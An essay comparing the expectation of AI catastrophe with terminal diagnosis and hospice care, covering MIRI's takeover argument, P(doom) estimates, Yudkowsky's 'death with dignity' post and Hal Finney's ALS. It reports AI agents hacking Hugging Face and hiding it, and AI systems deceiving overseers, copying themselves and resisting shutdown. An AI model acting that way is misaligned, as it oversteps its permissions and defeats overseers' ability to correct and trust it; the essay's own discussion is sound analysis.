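# Terminal illness and palliative care as models for living with expected AI catastrophe

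## What is being compared: a terminal diagnosis and the expectation of AI catastrophe

Some people who expect advanced artificial intelligence to kill everyone, or to permanently take control from humanity, compare their situation to a terminal illness. They borrow ideas from the care of dying patients about how to spend the remaining time, what to leave behind and how to grieve.

The comparison came up in the early 2020s on a discussion forum where someone had asked how shorter "AI timelines" (forecasts of when AI will match or exceed human abilities) were affecting people. One commenter, whose timeline had shortened by about 20 years in a few months, wrote that it was "like receiving a terminal diagnosis complete with uncertainty and relative isolation of suffering". The commenter sought counseling and took antidepressants, which helped. They threw more parties with loved ones, spent more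 freely, gave all their donations to work on preventing human extinction and similar disasters, and moved their career toward AI. They also kept saving for retirement, which most people with a year to live would not do.

Other people in the thread had opted out of a pension scheme or put off having a second child. One put their chance of dying from AI between the risks of dying from prostate cancer and colorectal cancer, which made it probably survivable but hard to ignore. So even among people who compare AI catastrophe to illness, some expect to die from it while others see a frightening but uncertain danger.

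### Why some people expect a catastrophe

People who expect an AI catastrophe fear that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Their expectation combines a view about how fast AI will improve with a view about how dangerous it will be, and many people hold the first view without the second.

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) breaks the view about speed into three claims. The first is that within a few years AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI systems, and that this feedback loop, known as recursive self-improvement, will speed up progress dramatically. The second is that the loop will quickly produce superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. The third is that superintelligence will transform the world soon after it arrives, whereas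 electricity and the internet took decades to do so.

The starkest case for danger comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Its cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "death with dignity" as a slogan for AI safety work in 2022, and its president is Nate Soares, a former Google engineer. Both contributed to a statement of the argument by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, which has five steps:

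1. AI will not stop improving at the human level. In the board game Go, it went in a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.
2. A superintelligent system will very likely act in pursuit of goals.
3. Those goals will very likely be the wrong ones. Making AI systems pursue what their developers or humanity intend is the task of AI alignment, and MIRI's researchers think the field is nowhere near able to do it for a superintelligence.
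4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. People use resources that it could put to other ends, and they might try to switch it off.
5. Governments can still avert the catastrophe with a sufficiently aggressive policy response.

Other people worry about less elaborate routes to catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists people using AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, and AI systems that deceive their overseers, copy themselves and resist shutdown. Some of this has already happened. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and in many cases tried to hide what they had done. As far as anyone knows, the attack did no lasting harm, and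 Soares took some hope from it because it showed parts of the argument in public before a disaster.

### How far the estimates differ

In this debate, a person's "P(doom)" is their own estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. The term was insiders' slang until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a surge of public attention over the following days. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed Coxon and gave a numerical estimate of the probability.

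| Who | Estimate | Of what | When, or on what condition | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 book | Almost certain | The end of human life | If anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods | Gioino |
| Soares, October 2026 | More than 50% | Humanity not surviving | Within 10 years | Gioino |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | More than 10% | Human extinction | Within 10 years | Axios |
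| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI pioneer | 10–20% | Human extinction caused by AI | No date given | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | No date given | Axios |

These people were not all answering the same question. Amodei's "really, really badly" could include many outcomes short of extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares's near certainty depends on a condition, and Soares thinks the world might still avoid meeting it: "I don't think it's inevitable." The estimates "more than 10%" and "more than 50%" do not contradict each other. The same person may also give different figures. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton giving 10% over 20 years as a reasonable number for governments, and also saying, in April 2024, that the risk was above 50%.

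Estimates vary widely even when everyone answers the same question. About 60 people at one gathering on AI safety estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median answer was 25%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. These people had chosen to attend the gathering, so their answers are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also object to the picture of AI's future behind the numbers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they reject "technological determinism", the idea that superintelligence will remake society by overcoming every obstacle. They think the speed at which people and organizations change will determine how fast AI transforms society, which leaves time to reform institutions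 and make society more resilient. They note that some of the AI industry's fiercest critics share its determinism. Kapoor and Narayanan had made the case at length in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal". For someone who accepts this view, AI may be dangerous, but a terminal diagnosis is the wrong starting point for thinking about it.

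Fear of AI catastrophe extends well beyond the people who estimate its probability. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of US adults released on September 30, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very and 35% somewhat), while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. In the same poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents, so the 73% can't be assumed to accept MIRI's argument. Because wording also affects survey answers, Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found that more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively in every one.

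### Prognosis, palliative care and hospice

A terminal diagnosis combines a diagnosis, which identifies the disease, with a prognosis that the disease will kill the patient fairly soon whatever anyone does. A prognosis is a forecast of how an illness will go, including how long the patient is likely to live. Doctors base it on the type and stage of the disease, the patient's condition, and records of how earlier patients with the same disease fared.

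Hospice is care for people who will probably die soon, usually after treatment aimed at the disease has stopped. Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, covers hospice if doctors certify that a patient probably has six months or less to live and the patient gives up coverage for treatment meant to cure the illness.

Modern hospice owes most to Cicely Saunders, an English nurse and social worker who retrained as a doctor to work on the pain of dying patients. In 1967 she opened St Christopher's Hospice in London, which combined care with research and teaching. Hospital doctors at the time often withheld strong painkillers until a patient was in agony. Saunders gave them at regular intervals so that the pain did not return between doses. She also argued that dying people suffer from "total pain", which is physical, emotional, social and spiritual, and that staff had to attend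 to all of it.

In the 1970s the Canadian surgeon Balfour Mount took these methods into a large teaching hospital in Montreal. He called them "palliative care" because "hospice" suggested a poorhouse to French speakers. Over the following decades doctors began to ask why such relief should wait until treatment had failed. By 2002 the World Health Organization was describing palliative care as suitable early in an illness, together with chemotherapy and other treatment meant to prolong life. The term now means care that relieves the suffering of seriously ill people, which doctors can give alongside treatment of the disease. Hospice is palliative care at the end of life. Many people who receive palliative care have years to live, and some recover.

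Saunders's idea of total pain also helps explain why people frightened of AI look to palliative care, which has developed and tested ways of talking about death. *The Present State of Existential Interventions Within Palliative Care* (Terao and Satoh, 2022) found 19 randomized trials of psychological therapies that dealt with death, isolation, freedom and the loss of meaning, mostly for patients with advanced cancer. Some improved patients' sense of meaning and purpose, but there were few trials of each therapy and the results were mixed.

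A person who applies the hospice model to AI has concluded that catastrophe can no longer be prevented, whereas palliative care allows people to look after their own distress, and other people's, while still trying to prevent it. Soares no longer saves for retirement and thinks humanity probably won't last another decade, but he still told an interviewer, "I do everything I can to stop this eventuality."

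### The comparison, part by part

Nearly everyone around a dying hospital patient will go on living, but with AI, as the commenter who worked out cancer odds remarked, everyone else in the world has the disease too. The patient could therefore be each person, facing their own early death, or humanity, with its children, its projects and whatever future it would have had. People switch between these views. Another commenter in the thread took comfort from having expected to die in about 50 years anyway, since 20 years still felt like a long time. They then admitted that this view was selfish and didn't address the loss of everyone else.

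The next difference is who makes the diagnosis. An oncologist can point to a scan, a biopsy and the records of thousands of people with the same tumor. Doctors' forecasts of survival are often wrong, but other doctors can check them against what happened. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) objects that forecasts of AI catastrophe have no such basis, because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a track record of predicting one. Most people still take a figure from a company's head of alignment science as an expert's measurement, though Axios wrote that inside a lab, a 10% P(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Anthropic was also weeks from a stock market listing when Hubinger spoke, and some people took the warning for marketing. Quinnipiac University found that 74% of Americans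 have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many people reach the diagnosis on their own, from essays, podcasts and the latest model releases, and then find that hardly anyone takes it seriously.

The cause of death also differs. A tumor is already in the body when the doctor finds it, and nobody put it there on purpose. In MIRI's argument, people are killed by superintelligence, a machine that does not yet exist but that companies are trying to build. Medically, a person who expects to die this way is less like a cancer patient than like a worker who learns that their employer plans to fill the building with asbestos. They feel well and have no symptoms to watch, unless incidents like the Hugging Face attack count as symptoms.

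Treatment then means anything that lowers the chance of catastrophe. Researchers work on alignment. Soares wants governments to treat superintelligence as at least as dangerous as nuclear weapons. When asked what an unlimited budget should buy, he chose the supply chain for AI chips, so that it could be shut off. Kapoor and colleagues would put more effort into resilience, so that society can absorb harm from AI that alignment fails to prevent. A cancer patient can accept or refuse chemotherapy, but no one can carry out any of these treatments alone. A halt to AI development, for example, works only if companies and governments on several continents comply. People draw opposite lessons from this. One forum user argued that nobody short of a billionaire can do anything, that people with untreatable illnesses make their peace for the same reason, and that a disease one can try to fight is crueler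 than one that leaves no choice. Soares, also facing long odds, cited C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay on living under the threat of the atomic bomb. Lewis wanted people to be doing ordinary things such as playing tennis if the bomb came, whereas Soares would have them lobbying for nonproliferation treaties.

Bereavement is the weakest part of the comparison. When a patient dies, relatives and friends grieve, keep the photographs, finish the work and raise the children. Extinction would leave nobody to do this. Permanent loss of control might leave survivors, but it is hard to guess what they would inherit. People can grieve over extinction only beforehand, and they often grieve for particular things, like the second child that a couple in the forum thread wanted and did not have.

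In medicine, the patient, relative and doctor are also different people, whereas in the AI case one person can hold several of these roles at once. The commenter with the "terminal diagnosis" was a patient in the counselor's office and something like a relative at the parties, among people they feared losing. They also became a would-be doctor when they changed careers to work on the problem. Codes of medical ethics generally advise doctors not to treat themselves or their close family, because fear and attachment distort judgment. People who work on AI risk and believe the prognosis can't follow that advice, because they and their families are among those threatened.

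## "Death with dignity" as a slogan for AI safety work

On April 1, 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky announced a new MIRI strategy called "death with dignity" in the title of a post on LessWrong, the forum he had founded. He thought humanity had almost no chance of surviving advanced AI. He argued that people working on the problem should stop depending on the hope of success for motivation and should aim to make very bad odds slightly better. The post drew more than 500 comments, many of them about the slogan rather than the odds.

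### The argument of the post

Yudkowsky began by saying that MIRI had not solved alignment and that he expected even good work by others to come too late. His example was research led by Chris Olah into what goes on inside AI systems. At best, he thought, it would let an engineer warn managers that a system might be planning to deceive them. The managers would ask what to do, and nobody would know. They would then carry on because the warning was uncertain and competitors were close behind. If the more careful companies did stop, a less careful one would build the same thing about a year later.

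Some people who accept this picture give up, because even a project that doubles such a small chance of survival seems to take it only "from 0% to 0%". Others pick a scheme that probably won't work and act as if it will, reasoning that everyone will die anyway if it fails. Yudkowsky objected that nobody stops at one convenient assumption. A person who assumes three lucky breaks, each with a one in ten chance, is planning for one future in a thousand. He also thought that desperate schemes usually do harm, and that they use up resources that realistic work needs.

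Yudkowsky proposed changing the goal from survival to dignity. Humanity would die with more dignity if someone had warned the managers than if nobody had noticed the danger. A serious but failed attempt to produce such a warning would also be more dignified than no attempt. Efforts like these also make survival slightly more likely, and Yudkowsky defined dignity by that effect, measuring it in humanity's log odds of survival. If he turned out to be wrong about the situation in some helpful way, the people who had kept working on the real problem would be best placed to take advantage of it.

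Much of the post is advice on conduct, in question-and-answer form. A dignified person doesn't run through the streets wailing, but may break down in private or with a trusted friend. They don't lie to keep people calm, because nobody would believe them later, when cooperation might matter. They also don't abandon their ethics for the cause, since the extreme acts that tempt desperate people would not save the world. Asked by an imagined questioner whether dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight, Yudkowsky answers "Don't be ridiculous", because giving up would not improve the odds. He was nonetheless working less hard himself. He had partly burned himself out in the years when he put the chance of survival at around 50%, and he felt he could now be "a little kind" to himself.

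### How much of it was a joke

At the end of the post, the questioner asks whether all this is an April Fool's joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky replies, before adding that it is a preview of what he might need to say later. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, explained in a comment approved by Yudkowsky and Soares that the title and this last exchange were jokes and the rest was sincere. MIRI had not given up, and it did not require its staff to think in terms of dignity or to share Yudkowsky's estimate. Five of its researchers had answered a survey that Bensinger ran a year earlier and put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Bensinger took the "0%" loosely, to mean a chance of survival so low that people could make a lot of progress and still not reach 10%.

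Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), also took the post seriously, because he had heard Yudkowsky make nearly all the same points on other days of the year. But many readers remained unsure whether to take it seriously. Speyer, in *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for a secular winter solstice gathering, quoted the post at length but admitted not knowing how far Yudkowsky endorsed it. One commenter wrote that the post had brought them to tears and asked for guidance on coping.

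Some of the ambiguity was deliberate. Yudkowsky wrote that people moved by reassurances about AI would probably be happier and more productive if they kept believing them, and the joke ending gave them a way to do so. Doctors also let patients choose how much to know, but they ask before giving the prognosis.

### The measure in numbers

The odds of survival are the chance that humanity survives divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the chance of survival is 1%, the odds are 1 to 99. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and doubling the odds adds exactly one bit:

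log odds = log₂(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of survival.

| Chance of survival | Odds | Log odds, in bits | Gain in log odds | Gain in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 1:999 to 1:499 | −9.96 to −8.96 | 1.00 bit | 0.1 percentage points |
| 1% to 2% | 1:99 to 1:49 | −6.63 to −5.61 | 1.01 bits | 1 percentage point |
| 50% to 67% | 1:1 to 2:1 | 0 to 1 | 1 bit | 17 percentage points |

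By this measure the three improvements are worth about the same amount of dignity, although the last adds roughly 170 times as much probability as the first.

Measuring dignity in log odds helps keep people motivated. To someone who puts the chance of survival at 0.1%, a project that adds a tenth of a percentage point may hardly seem worth doing. In log odds, the same project covers a tenth of the distance to an even chance, because ten projects worth one bit each would raise the chance of survival from 0.1% to about 50%. Yudkowsky agreed that enough dignity would add up to survival, but he told readers not to get their hopes up because he expected only a handful of such projects and plenty of bad news to cancel them out. Log odds also let people who disagree about the chance of survival agree that a project is worth one bit, as a commenter on the forum pointed out.

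The obvious objection is that survival is what matters, and one bit of log odds adds far more to the probability of survival when the odds are near even. Yudkowsky accepted this, writing that some periods are more important than others and that this was why he had worked hardest when he thought the chances were close to 50%. So people can't use log odds to decide how much of their lives to spend on the problem, or whether to work on a different problem with better prospects. For a person with a single overall estimate, log odds make the gain feel larger but don't change which project is best, because whatever raises the probability most also raises the log odds most.

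The measure can mislead people who are unsure of the odds. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance to a grim view, on which the chance of survival is 0.1%, and a 10% chance to a hopeful view, on which it is 50%. One project would add two bits if the grim view is right and nothing otherwise. A second would add one bit if the hopeful view is right and nothing otherwise. Averaged over both views, the first project adds 1.8 bits and the second only 0.1. Yet the second raises the overall chance of survival by about 1.7 percentage points, while the first raises it by less than 0.3. A commenter made the general point that it's sensible to favor actions that would work if one's pessimism is mistaken, and that averaging log odds removes the reason to do so.

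Another commenter showed that maximizing average log odds can lead a person to prefer a lower chance of survival. A coin toss between a 0.1% chance and a 1% chance gives 0.55% overall, which is better than a flat 0.5%. But the average of the two log odds corresponds to about 0.32%, so a person who maximized it would choose the flat 0.5%. They might also avoid learning how bad things were, since the news could lower their expected score.

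Yudkowsky replied by comparing the measure to a gambler's rule. A gambler who expects many more bets tries to build up their money by betting a fraction of it each time, because staking everything on a 51% chance of doubling it could end the game. Similarly, people facing long odds should collect small multiplying gains until the odds are good enough to be guided by probability directly. He wrote that the long-run goal is absolute probabilities, and that dignity is a short-term substitute that gives people something to feel good about on the way.

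### Three meanings of the phrase

Most people know "death with dignity" from medicine. Oregon's Death with Dignity Act, in force since 1997, lets doctors prescribe lethal drugs to terminally ill adults who ask for them. When Ladish searched Google for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients ending their own lives. Someone who understands the slogan this way will take it as advice to choose when to die, which is close to the opposite of what Yudkowsky wanted.

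The phrase can also describe a patient who accepts the prognosis and waits calmly. Ladish pictured such a patient as "Peaceful, not panicking, but not fighting to survive." This is a little unfair to patients, since someone receiving palliative care can believe that they will probably die and still take chemotherapy. Scott Alexander, a blogger, later gave a speech about Hal Finney, a programmer who faced a fatal illness. But many people hear acceptance in the phrase, and some of them respect it. One reader of Yudkowsky's later writing, who wanted to campaign for AI safety, saw as much dignity in declining to fight cancer as in fighting it. For that reader, a fixed 99% chance of doom was a reason to make peace and stop campaigning.

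A commenter on Ladish's post thought Yudkowsky had meant dying as a soldier does, fighting to the end, and suggested "die fighting with dignity". Another suggested "die with honor". The soldier comparison fits Yudkowsky's post best, since he rejects acceptance and praises anyone who helps humanity go down with more of a fight. But a soldier who dies holding a position usually gains time for other people, who may remember it. Yudkowsky wrote of what would look better on humanity's tombstone, though after extinction no one would be left to read it. His log-odds definition avoids this problem, because improving the odds is good whether or not anyone admires the effort. However, the word "dignity" gets much of its emotional force from an imagined onlooker, and Yudkowsky was counting on that force to keep people working.

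None of these meanings matches what researchers measure when they ask dying patients about dignity, which includes whether patients feel they are a burden to others.

### Giving up, or playing to win

The best-known objection came from a commenter called AI_WAIFU, who wrote that making dignity the goal was emotionally "tantamount to giving up", whatever the odds and whatever the best course of action. AI_WAIFU wanted a wonderful future and doubted that they would fight nearly as hard for dignity. If humanity did survive, they also didn't want to look back on a version of themselves who had settled for dying well.

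The objection is about psychology, and a person can share it while fully accepting Yudkowsky's estimate. One reply compared AI_WAIFU's attitude to that of someone who sets out early in life to build a time machine. As evidence mounts that it won't work, they can't bear to settle for a lesser goal because success would be so valuable, and they never build something possible. Bensinger liked both AI_WAIFU's comment and the original post, and thought they guarded against different failures. Yudkowsky was worried about people losing touch with reality, and AI_WAIFU about people losing the will to work. Bensinger advised readers to try different attitudes and keep whichever worked for them, and he would not have recommended the dignity framing to everyone.

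Ladish tried to find a slogan that would avoid both failures. He agreed that the aim was to maximize the log odds of survival, but he found "dying with dignity" depressing and proposed "playing to your outs" instead. The phrase comes from card games such as Magic: The Gathering, where outs are the cards that could still win the game for a losing player. A good player who is far behind knows that defeat is likely, but works out which cards are outs and plays on the assumption that one will turn up, because limiting the damage would only delay defeat. Ladish thought that this called for the same actions as Yudkowsky's strategy and differed only in mood, but that the mood mattered.

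Several people replied that the comparison fails because a card player can know what is in the deck, while people in real life don't know all their outs and are wrong about some they think they have. Someone who thinks buying time is the only hope may do something drastic to buy it, and so ruin chances they never noticed. A hundred people each playing to their own outs could easily work against one another. One commenter added that a plan that does enormous damage is much easier to devise than one that solves the problem, so a few reckless people would be enough to outweigh the good the slogan did for everyone else.

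Ladish granted that this was a real risk and that he didn't know of any outs. For now, playing to them meant looking for them and working on things that any successful plan would probably need. He thought the greater danger was that too few people were trying to come up with good plans. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail had hurt their motivation. Ladish was very confident that "dying with dignity" was wrong for him, but much less sure that his own phrase would suit people in general.

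A commenter defended Yudkowsky's phrase on more practical grounds, arguing that when two plans both seem to leave almost no chance of survival, people can't directly judge which is less likely to end in death but may still be able to tell which is more dignified. The word would then help people choose between plans as well as motivate them, but only if their sense of dignity tracks the odds of survival, and nobody in the discussion offered evidence that it does.

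No study appears to measure how either slogan affects people's effort. The available evidence is testimony from people who chose to comment, and it is mixed. One wrote that both attitudes helped motivate them, and another that the thought of everyone they knew dying soon motivated them more than hope did. Ladish's alignment researcher is a single case, reported secondhand. It is plausible that despair makes people work less, but also that false hope makes them work on the wrong things, and counting hours worked would detect only the first effect.

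### What Yudkowsky has said since

In *Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A* (2023), the hosts of the podcast Bankless asked Yudkowsky about a line they attributed to someone at MIRI, that its people had given up hope but not the fight. He answered, "I mean, what else is there to do?" and said that without good ideas, he would try the mediocre ones.

MIRI soon made public communication and policy its top priority. In its April newsletter, MIRI (2024) wrote that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time but relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. The 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares has a chapter called "Where There's Life, There's Hope", though *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, is less optimistic than they are about delaying superintelligence.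 Unlike most patients whose doctors have run out of drugs, Yudkowsky and his colleagues had a different kind of treatment to hope for, because people were still deciding whether to build what they feared would kill them.

The belief has still shaped how they live. Soares and Yudkowsky write in *What does it do to your daily life to believe all of this?* that Soares left the technology industry in 2014 for a third of his previous salary. Neither man is saving for retirement, but they think this reveals little, since both would be financially secure even if the world lasted into their old age.

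*Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, published in December 2025, is Yudkowsky's fullest account of how he copes. He describes three habits and warns that hardly anyone will be able to copy them. First, as a writer, he considers the person who goes mad as the world ends a cliché, and he refuses to act like one. Second, he refuses to make the end of the world a story about himself. He sympathizes with President Truman's anger at J. Robert Oppenheimer, who, as Yudkowsky tells it, tried to make nuclear weapons be about his own remorse. Third, he simply decides to stay sane.

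He explains the decision by describing how he sometimes gets himself out of bed. He pictures himself getting up a few seconds from now and lets the picture turn into movement. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan, so he isn't tricking himself into believing anything. He thinks people who keep telling themselves it would be natural to fall apart are likewise making a plan to do so. He writes that "sanity is a skill issue," except for people whose problem lies in their brain chemistry, for whom medication may work better than clear thinking.

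Some readers found this useful. Raymond Arnold, who had asked him to write the post, had noticed himself becoming melodramatic about AI risk and said it helped to be reminded that he could choose not to be. Another reader had once asked a friend with anorexia whether she had considered not being anorexic, and two weeks later the friend thanked them for helping to cure her. That reader expected such advice to be useless to more than 95% of people in her position.

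In the discussion of *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, Kaj Sotala said that people whose sense of meaning depends on leaving a mark on the world may not know what a sane response would be if there will be no world to leave it on. Yudkowsky replied that they could start with the plan "Stay still, die quietly" and replace it as soon as they thought of a better one. That plan rules out doing something crazy, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to keep going, which "dignity" was meant to supply in 2022.

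A researcher in the same discussion did not plan to go insane but was very anxious about everyone dying. Anxiety had kept him awake until his girlfriend suggested that he stop reading *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, before bed. A doctoral student in clinical psychology recommended self-compassion exercises for people like him, because people can do them without changing their circumstances or treating their fear as out of proportion to the danger.

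## Two people with diagnoses of their own: Hal Finney and Matthew Gray

Hal Finney and Matthew Gray both had an incurable disease of the nervous system, and both belonged to the community in which "death with dignity" became a slogan. Gray himself compares illness with AI. Finney died in 2014, and eight years later Scott Alexander turned Finney's story into advice about AI.

### Finney's illness

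Finney was a programmer who helped build PGP, a widely used program for encrypting email, and in January 2009 he received the first bitcoin payment. He recalled in *Bitcoin and Me* (2013) that he began that year in the best shape of his life, training for a marathon with runs of more than 20 miles. Then he started to slur his words, and his hands grew weak. In August doctors diagnosed him with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which kills the nerve cells that carry signals from the brain to the muscles. Patients lose the ability to talk, walk and eventually breathe, usually within two to five years.

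Finney announced his diagnosis on LessWrong in October 2009, in a post titled *Dying Outside*. He began with a joke about a doctor who tells a patient that he has a fatal disease. The patient asks how long he has left, and the doctor says "Ten." When the patient asks "Ten what?", the doctor looks at his watch and says "Nine."

Finney wrote that his own news was not as bad as that, because ALS would normally leave his mind intact and was only "mostly fatal". When the breathing muscles fail, a ventilator attached through an opening in the windpipe can keep a patient alive indefinitely. Finney was surprised to learn that more than 90% of patients decline it and die. He thought probably fewer than 1% arrange for it while they are still fairly healthy, when it has the best chance of working.

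Finney attributed refusals of ventilators partly to the heavy load on caregivers and partly to a mistaken assumption that life without movement would be poor. He said most patients on ventilators call their lives acceptable or good, but conceded that those who choose ventilators may not be typical. NCPA, a think tank, quoted him in a blog post titled *If You Had ALS, Which Option Would You Choose?* A commenter on the post who had discussed the choice with patients wrote that well-informed people often prefer the less invasive option. This is only one blog comment, but it suggests that patients who refuse may understand the choice well.

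"I hope that when the time comes, I will choose life," Finney wrote. His plan depended on still being able to communicate. The physicist Stephen Hawking, who had lived with ALS for more than 40 years, was said to type ten words a minute by twitching a cheek muscle. Finney hoped to read, exchange messages and perhaps write open source software in the same way, and he was already using a free service to make a synthetic copy of his voice. In comments below the post, he remarked that people with ALS talked only about what they could no longer do. He was looking forward to some of the things that would be new to him, which included driving a power wheelchair and controlling a computer with his eyes.

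He had doubted the diagnosis at first. The specialist had called him the least affected of all his patients, and his symptoms had hardly changed in three months. By October his voice was much weaker, his right hand had become weaker than his left, and he estimated that he was "about 90% functional".

Finney had also been a client of Alcor, a cryonics organization, for about 20 years. Cryonics means preserving people at very low temperatures after legal death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Finney had always considered it a long shot, and was surprised by how much it reassured him once he was ill: "it helps tremendously to have reasons for hope".

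His post prompted one reader to take on a different danger. At a recent conference, Yudkowsky had pointed at a random member of the audience and told them to save the world, because people are more likely to act when asked individually. The reader decided to take this joke personally, replied "I accept", and then panicked about how to begin.

By 2013 Finney was essentially paralyzed. He ate and breathed through tubes, controlled his computer with an eye tracker and spoke through a synthesizer. He had built a device that let him adjust his wheelchair with his eyes. He still programmed, about 50 times more slowly than before, and was writing software to make bitcoin wallets more secure. He called his life "very satisfying." He thought the software needed only documentation, but he never quite finished it, according to the Human Rights Foundation's *About Hal*. His wife Fran, a physical therapist,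 spent most of her days caring for him. The family sold some of his bitcoins to pay for his treatment, the New York Times reported in its obituary, *Hal Finney, Cryptographer and Bitcoin Pioneer*.

When a Forbes reporter visited him for *Nakamoto's Neighbor*, Finney, then 57, could answer questions only with barely visible eye movements. He had made clear that he wanted no more life support once he could not communicate. In August 2014, according to Alcor's *Case Summary*, an air ambulance took him and Fran to a hospital near Alcor's headquarters in Arizona, where staff made sure he was unconscious and then disconnected the ventilator. Alcor's chief executive, Max More (2014), wrote in *Hal Finney cryopreserved* that the doctors expected him to stop breathing within an hour. He breathed for another 38 hours and died on August 28, at 58. Alcor's team then began replacing his blood with a fluid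 that prevents ice from forming, before cooling his body to −196°C for storage.

He had lived five years after the diagnosis, at the far end of the usual range. A ventilator might have kept him alive longer, but he had never wanted to survive without being able to communicate.

### Changing one's mind by the right amount

Alexander told this story at a secular winter solstice gathering in December 2022. The first half, *Dying Outside, Part 1*, by Finney and Alexander, is mostly Finney's 2009 post. The second half is *Dying Outside, Part 2*, by Finney, More and Alexander. In it, Alexander read out the later updates and then turned to AI. Right afterwards, the audience blew out the last candle and sat in the dark for a minute.

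He said he hated the "death with dignity" framing. Officially, he agreed with people like the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that humanity's chances "are actually pretty good". But he admitted that the phrase cleared the mind. Since everyone was debating it, he wanted them to think about a man who had literally died with dignity.

Alexander argued that despair is an error of reasoning as well as a moral failing. His community values precision, which means changing one's beliefs by exactly the right amount in response to each piece of evidence. Someone who learns that they will die in a few years and changes nothing is in denial, but someone who sinks into bottomless depression has changed too much, because they will still wake up tomorrow with 24 hours in which to work, play and do what needs doing. The question is then how to live with the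 diagnosis, and Finney chose to spend time with his family, work on software he loved and post comments on LessWrong. In Alexander's words, he "fought hard, hoped for a miracle, but didn't depend on one."

Finney's remark about insurance fits this better than anything Alexander quoted. After his diagnosis he could no longer buy life insurance. He regretted the result, since his family would have been better off if he had bought more, but he didn't decide that he had reasoned badly. He wrote in the comments on *Dying Outside* that the result didn't change the considerations that had made more insurance look like a bad gamble when he was healthy.

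For beliefs, "the right amount" has an exact meaning, which comes from Bayes' theorem:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is false)

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient with slurred speech has a 20% chance of having ALS, which is odds of 1 to 4. A test then gives a result that is 12 times as common in people with ALS as in similar patients without it. The odds become 12 to 4, a 75% chance. Doctors can get both the 20% and the factor of 12 by counting earlier patients, which is also how they get the forecast of two to five years. Finney could also check the forecast every few weeks against changes in his own hands and voice.

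Nobody has such counts for AI catastrophe, and people don't even agree on whether incidents like the Hugging Face attack should raise or lower their estimate of the risk. So a person can fully accept Alexander's advice and still not know whether a given piece of AI news should change their estimate a little or a lot. The theorem also applies only to beliefs, so it can't determine how sad someone should be or whether they should change jobs.

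For AI, the closest equivalent to patient records is the history of predicted apocalypses. Alexander drew on it when he said that the world had been producing fake ones for 5,000 years. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists the modern ones that people have blamed on industrial technology: nuclear war, toxic pollution, exhausted resources, overpopulation and global warming. None has destroyed civilization so far, though nuclear war could still happen. This record is a reason to be wary of any new prediction of doom, but the dangers have different causes, so it is much weaker evidence about AI than the records of ALS patients were about Finney. Also, anyone looking back will find that humanity survived, however large the danger of extinction was.

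Alexander did not quite follow his own rule. He told the audience that the next morning he would again agree with those who think humanity has a fighting chance, as if a gloomier estimate were acceptable on the darkest night of the year. This barely weakens his argument, because living well is good advice whether the chance of catastrophe is 5% or 95%. For the same reason, the advice can't help anyone decide how much of their life to spend on prevention.

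He also edited Finney's words for flow, and one cut changes their meaning. In the speech, Finney calls his life satisfying and then says "I'm comfortable with my legacy", which sounds like a judgment of his life's work. In the original, Finney has just explained that his bitcoins are in a safe deposit box and that his son and daughter are "tech savvy" enough to manage them, so "legacy" there means an inheritance, which only people with heirs can leave.

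Finney hoped to be revived, so he was not simply resigned to dying. Alexander jokingly called this side of the story "necromancy" and declined to choose between it and Finney's emotional resilience. He told the audience that prediction markets put Finney's chance of being revived at 6%. Finney's calm rested partly on that hope, but someone who expects AI to kill everyone can't count on anyone being left to revive them.

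### C. S. Lewis on the atomic bomb

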